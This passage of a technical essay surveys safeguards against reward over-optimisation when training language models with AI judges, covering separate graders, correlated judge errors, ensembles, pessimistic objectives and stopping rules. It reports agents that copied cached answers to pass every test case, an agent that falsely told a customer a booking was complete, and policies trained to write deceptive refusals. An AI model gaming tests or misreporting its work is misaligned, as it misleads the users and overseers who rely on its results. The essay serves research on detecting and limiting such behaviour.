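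Keeping the change small doesn't always help either. Wahi's framework paper gives an example with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 at the start. When the scorer overrated two rare, poor outputs, a restricted set of changes, representing limited prompt edits, raised the true reward to 0.60. Picking the highest-scoring sample raised it to 0.68 at first, then lowered it to 0.10 as the number of samples grew to 4,096. But when the scorer overrated a worthless output that was already common, the restricted changes cut the true reward to 0.04.

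The different kinds of loop can also affect one another. A rewritten prompt may lead the model to use more of the phrases that the judge scores highly. If answers containing those phrases become the chosen responses in the next round of DPO, the model may keep using the phrases after the developer has deleted the prompt.

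## Safeguards and what they have been shown to achieve

In the running example, one judge both labelled the pairs and reported the progress, and it could easily have chosen the checkpoint too. A first safeguard is to use a different grader for each job. The training grader scores the most answers, so it has to be cheap to run. A second grader compares checkpoints and recipes. A third, ideally a group of people, scores only the finished model, and the developer doesn't change that model in response to the scores.

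### Separate graders

*MedAD-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated two of these roles when training small models to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images and explain their answers. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, scored the explanations during training. To check its scoring beforehand, annotators with medical backgrounds labelled 3,000 explanations. The team used 2,000 of them to refine MedGemma-4B's instructions. On the other 1,000, its agreement with the annotators was 96.3% with the refined instructions, compared with 83.9% with the original ones.

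Three different models then evaluated the trained model. They saw each explanation but not the image or the chosen answer, and inferred which answer the explanation supported. The majority's inference matched the trained model's answer 97.3% of the time, up from 94.4% before reinforcement learning. The figure was 93.7% when the team rewarded correct answers but not good explanations.

The improvement therefore appeared with judges that were not used to compute the reward. But one of the three judges was from the Qwen family, as was the main trained model. The annotators had checked MedGemma on explanations written before reinforcement learning, so the 96.3% may not hold for explanations written by the trained model.

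Even judges from different families tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine judges got the label wrong, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39, from which one can calculate how many independent judges the panel of n is worth:

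effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 votes.

Suppose a developer uses one judge for training and another for checking, and each is wrong on 32% of items, about the average in this test. The checking judge is then wrong on 59% (0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68) of the items that the training judge gets wrong, so it catches about four in ten of the training judge's mistakes. The true catch rate may be somewhat higher, because a questionable reference label makes several judges look wrong at once.

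Switching to a different model family may still help. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that doing this and drawing test questions from source documents together protected their automatic evaluation of written reports against circular judging. They credit the two measures jointly, so the contribution of each is unclear.

### How a held-out evaluation wears out

A held-out evaluation stops being independent once its results guide decisions. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, the one with the highest score got it by luck, so its score overstates how good it is. This error can grow over many decisions.

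Ten yes-or-no decisions can lead to 1,024 (2¹⁰) different final models. In the worst case, the developer ends up with the highest-scoring of 1,024 equally good models, whose score is about 3.2 standard errors too high on average. With 400 prompts and a pass rate near 50%, that is about 8 percentage points. Real decisions usually inflate the score much less, but the possible inflation grows with every decision, and adding prompts reduces it only slowly.

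A test loses its usefulness as a measure faster when developers read the failed answers. A developer who writes training prompts to fix those failures has trained on the test, even if none of the prompts copy its questions.

Wahi tried to limit both leaks in the prompt-rewriting loops described in the previous section. The program split the cases once and reported only the overall pass rate for the held-out cases. On the largest set of cases, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim of generalisation. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could shift the result by one case. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

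Once repeated use has made an evaluation unreliable, only new prompts can make it reliable again. A developer with a fixed number of human judgments should therefore divide them in advance and leave one part unused until the end.

### Grades tied to something checkable

A grader's opinion matters less if a program can verify part of the answer. Zhou's commit-first judge used this idea for maths problems. Zhang and colleagues multiplied MedGemma's score for an explanation by 1 if the answer matched the answer key and by 0 if it didn't, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis scored zero. Accuracy reached 95.1% with this reward, compared with 92.8% without the explanation score.

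A developer can build preference pairs by requiring the chosen answer to pass a check and using a judge only to choose between answers that both pass. The benefit isn't guaranteed. Tülu 3 reports little gain from removing chosen responses that broke checkable constraints.

Checks also fail if the model can find the expected answers. In Wahi's early contract-analysis runs, agents with access to files found cached results and copied the answers. They passed all 47 cases, but the same system passed only 68.1% in an environment without tools. A faulty case accidentally exposed the copying, because it required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no genuine analysis would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

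Sometimes a developer knows the real outcomes for past examples but can't check new ones. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses known outcomes to improve a judge's written criteria. The judge read records of an agent handling simulated customer-service requests, where software could verify whether the agent had succeeded. A model then studied the records the judge had got wrong and rewrote the criteria. The researchers kept the version with which the judge's verdicts best matched the outcomes of a separate set of records.

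In the final test, the judge passed 9 of the 52 failed attempts under generic criteria and 6 under the new ones. That is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as over-crediting failures "roughly half as often". In one of the three failures that only the new criteria caught, the agent had told the customer that the booking was complete even though the booking tool had returned an error.

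The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, passed only 2 of the 10 successful attempts under either set of criteria. Six of the eight attempts it passed under the new criteria were failures, so a model trained on its passes would learn mostly from bad examples. In a second test, on online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The study did not include training a model against the new criteria, so it doesn't show whether they resist exploitation.

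Changing how a judge gives its verdict may help more than changing its criteria. Wahi rewrote a code judge's rubric over four rounds, and the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%.

### Panels and reward-model ensembles

If three judges give one answer to a mortgage question marks of 9, 9 and 3, and another answer 7, 6 and 6, the first has the higher average. A cautious developer might still prefer the second, because the judge who gave the 3 could be the only one who noticed a serious fault.

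According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models in 2023 and optimised either the lowest of their scores or a score that penalises disagreement between them. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make the same mistake on unfamiliar responses. Their ensembles worked better when the members already differed before reward-model training.

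Researchers later looked for ensembles that need less computation or have more varied members. WARM, which Wolf and colleagues mention, averages the weights of several reward models so that only one has to run during training. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had their own small trained adapter resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in their output layer.

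Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what averaging can remove. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging the scores of five judges reduces the standard deviation of the error to 72% of a single judge's. No number of judges would reduce it below 63%, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

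Errors the judges share can't be detected from their scores, because the scores would be the same if the overrated answers really were better. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good, though disagreement is a sign of individual errors.

Afrin and Shihab also had judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. For 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Single judges picked a correct answer for about 7% of the problems on average. Using the average score of five judges raised this to 10%, a gain of 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overrated its chosen answers less than single judges did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was tiny, and only about 3% of its answers were correct, so the results may differ for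 stronger models.

A panel doesn't always beat its best member. In Kohli's experiments, the nine-judge panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% on three datasets, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. But *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel for checking e-commerce product labels that outperformed every individual judge, even though its 21 members were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same one.

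A developer can tell which case applies by comparing the panel with its best member on a few hundred human-labelled pairs. But that comparison covers only ordinary answers. When Zhou trained a model against a panel from three model families, the panel accepted far more wrong answers than before the training.

### Pessimistic objectives

Pessimistic objectives, mentioned earlier, discourage the policy from moving far towards responses that the data barely cover. One example is χPO, a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. DPO's loss uses log t, and χPO replaces it with t + log t:

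loss = −log σ( β [t_A + log t_A] − β [t_B + log t_B] )

As before, A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. The extra t comes from adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence is the average of (t − 1)² over the starting model's responses, so it rises steeply when the policy makes a rare response common.

A grader's large mistake on one response changes the best policy much less under χPO's objective than under DPO's. If one response's probability doesn't change and another's reward is higher by 10β, the second becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before under DPO. Under χPO it becomes only about 9 times as likely, because t + log t has to rise from 1 to 11, where t is the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one.

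χPO also reduces the incentive for likelihood displacement. Its penalty on a single response is lowest at 57% of the starting probability, compared with 37% under DPO.

Pipano and colleagues compared DPO and χPO with their own SquaredPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those of the untrained model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
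|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The newer methods largely prevented the decline, but none of them improved the model much. Ordinary DPO after one pass had the highest win rate in the table, although the differences in that row are within the margin of error. The settings were standard for DPO, which may have held the other methods back, and the comparison covers one model and one dataset.

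Pessimism also doesn't correct the labels. If the judge prefers headings in every kind of answer, the data cover headings well, so the objective does little to stop the policy from learning that preference.

### When to stop training

A developer can also let training run and watch for when the training score and a more trusted score diverge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the model on a separate medical benchmark.

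Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues base their diagnosis on the growth of the gap, from 29 to 44 points, rather than its size. A judge that is always stricter gives lower scores throughout, but that strictness can't make its scores fall while the other judge's rise. But the trusted judge's errors can also change during training. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained to write deceptive refusals kept improving on the trusted judge's score too.

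Yang and colleagues also tried to slow the decline by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria to keep the scores comparable. On science questions, the trusted score averaged 57.4% late in training with half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% with none left out. On medical questions, it averaged 30.1% compared with 28.2%. The ordinary run's peak was higher than these averages in both subjects, at 67.5% and 31.2%, so stopping it in time would have preserved more quality than leaving out criteria did. The two methods can be combined, and leaving out criteria reduces the quality lost if training stops too late.

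*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also reports that stopping training when a detector found reward hacking produced better win rates, as judged by GPT-4, than either the full run or a run with a KL penalty.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler rule, which is to stop training when a held-out evaluation score falls twice in a row and keep the best checkpoint. In a simulation, the rule caught 99% of over-optimised runs and stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of over-optimised runs and stopped 25% of healthy ones.

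These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulated healthy runs kept improving to the end. If a real run reaches a plateau and the measurement errors are independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. The rule would stop 52% of such runs within six measurements. Stopping does little harm if the model is no longer improving, but two small falls don't prove over-optimisation.

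How small a fall a developer can detect depends on the number of judgments. To compare two pass rates p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 60% to 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,500 independent judgments per model. Larger falls need far fewer:

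| Fall in pass rate | Judgments per model |
|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | about 1,500 |
| 60% to 50% | about 390 |
| 60% to 40% | about 95 |

With 200 judgments per model, a developer would detect the 5-point fall about 17% of the time. A small trusted sample can therefore reveal a collapse like the one on Yang's science questions, where the score fell by more than 20 points, but will usually miss a slight decline. Fifteen opinions on each of 100 answers don't count as 1,500 independent judgments, because they cover only 100 prompts. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of judgments needed, by about half if their results have a correlation of 0.5.

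Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one, so the developer should decide in advance how often to test and how large a fall will end the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how well the training score matches independent judgments on a fixed set of reference tasks, and points out that this uses up those judgments. The final result has to come from a different sample than the one used to decide when to stop.

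### A protocol for pairs from two variants

The table combines these safeguards for the developer who has two variants. Experiments support many of the individual steps, but none has tested the whole sequence.

| Stage | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Set aside separate prompts for choosing checkpoints and for the final comparison, each with its own grader | Experiments on shared graders; the three-way split is a judgement |
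| | Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and drop pairs with inconsistent verdicts | Experiments on position bias |
| | Have people label about 200 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts | Judgement |
| | Compare length, formatting, agreement with users and known exploits in the chosen and rejected answers | Experiments on inherited traits and on exposure |
| During training | Track the log-probability of the chosen answers as well as the margin | Experiments on displacement |
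| | Plot the training judge's score against a small trusted sample | Experiments; the schedule is a judgement |
| | Stop after a fall of a size fixed in advance, and keep the best checkpoint | Experiments; the size is a judgement |
| After training | Have people compare the old and new variants blind, on unused prompts and in random order | Experiments in translation; the sample size is a calculation |
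| | Test for faults that people may like, such as flattery | Judgement, informed by the GPT-4o update |

The 200 human labels are most useful if the developer counts the grader's mistakes separately for each variant. The formatting-biased grader described earlier would prefer variant A in about 138 of the 200 pairs and be wrong in 38 of those, but it would make no mistakes in the 62 pairs where it preferred B. An unbiased grader's mistakes would divide about equally between the variants. Human labels also contain errors, so the difference would be less clear in practice. If the mistakes clearly favour one variant, the developer needs to fix the grader or balance the feature that misleads it.

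The final comparison needs fewer judgments than the pass-rate test because each rater sees both answers and picks one. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with the same power takes about 785 comparisons without ties, and detecting 60% takes about 200. Each comparison should use a different prompt. If people prefer the new variant in half of 785 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%. The developer then has no good reason to report the judge's 0.9-point rise as an improvement. If the developer changes the recipe because of this result, the next final comparison needs new prompts.
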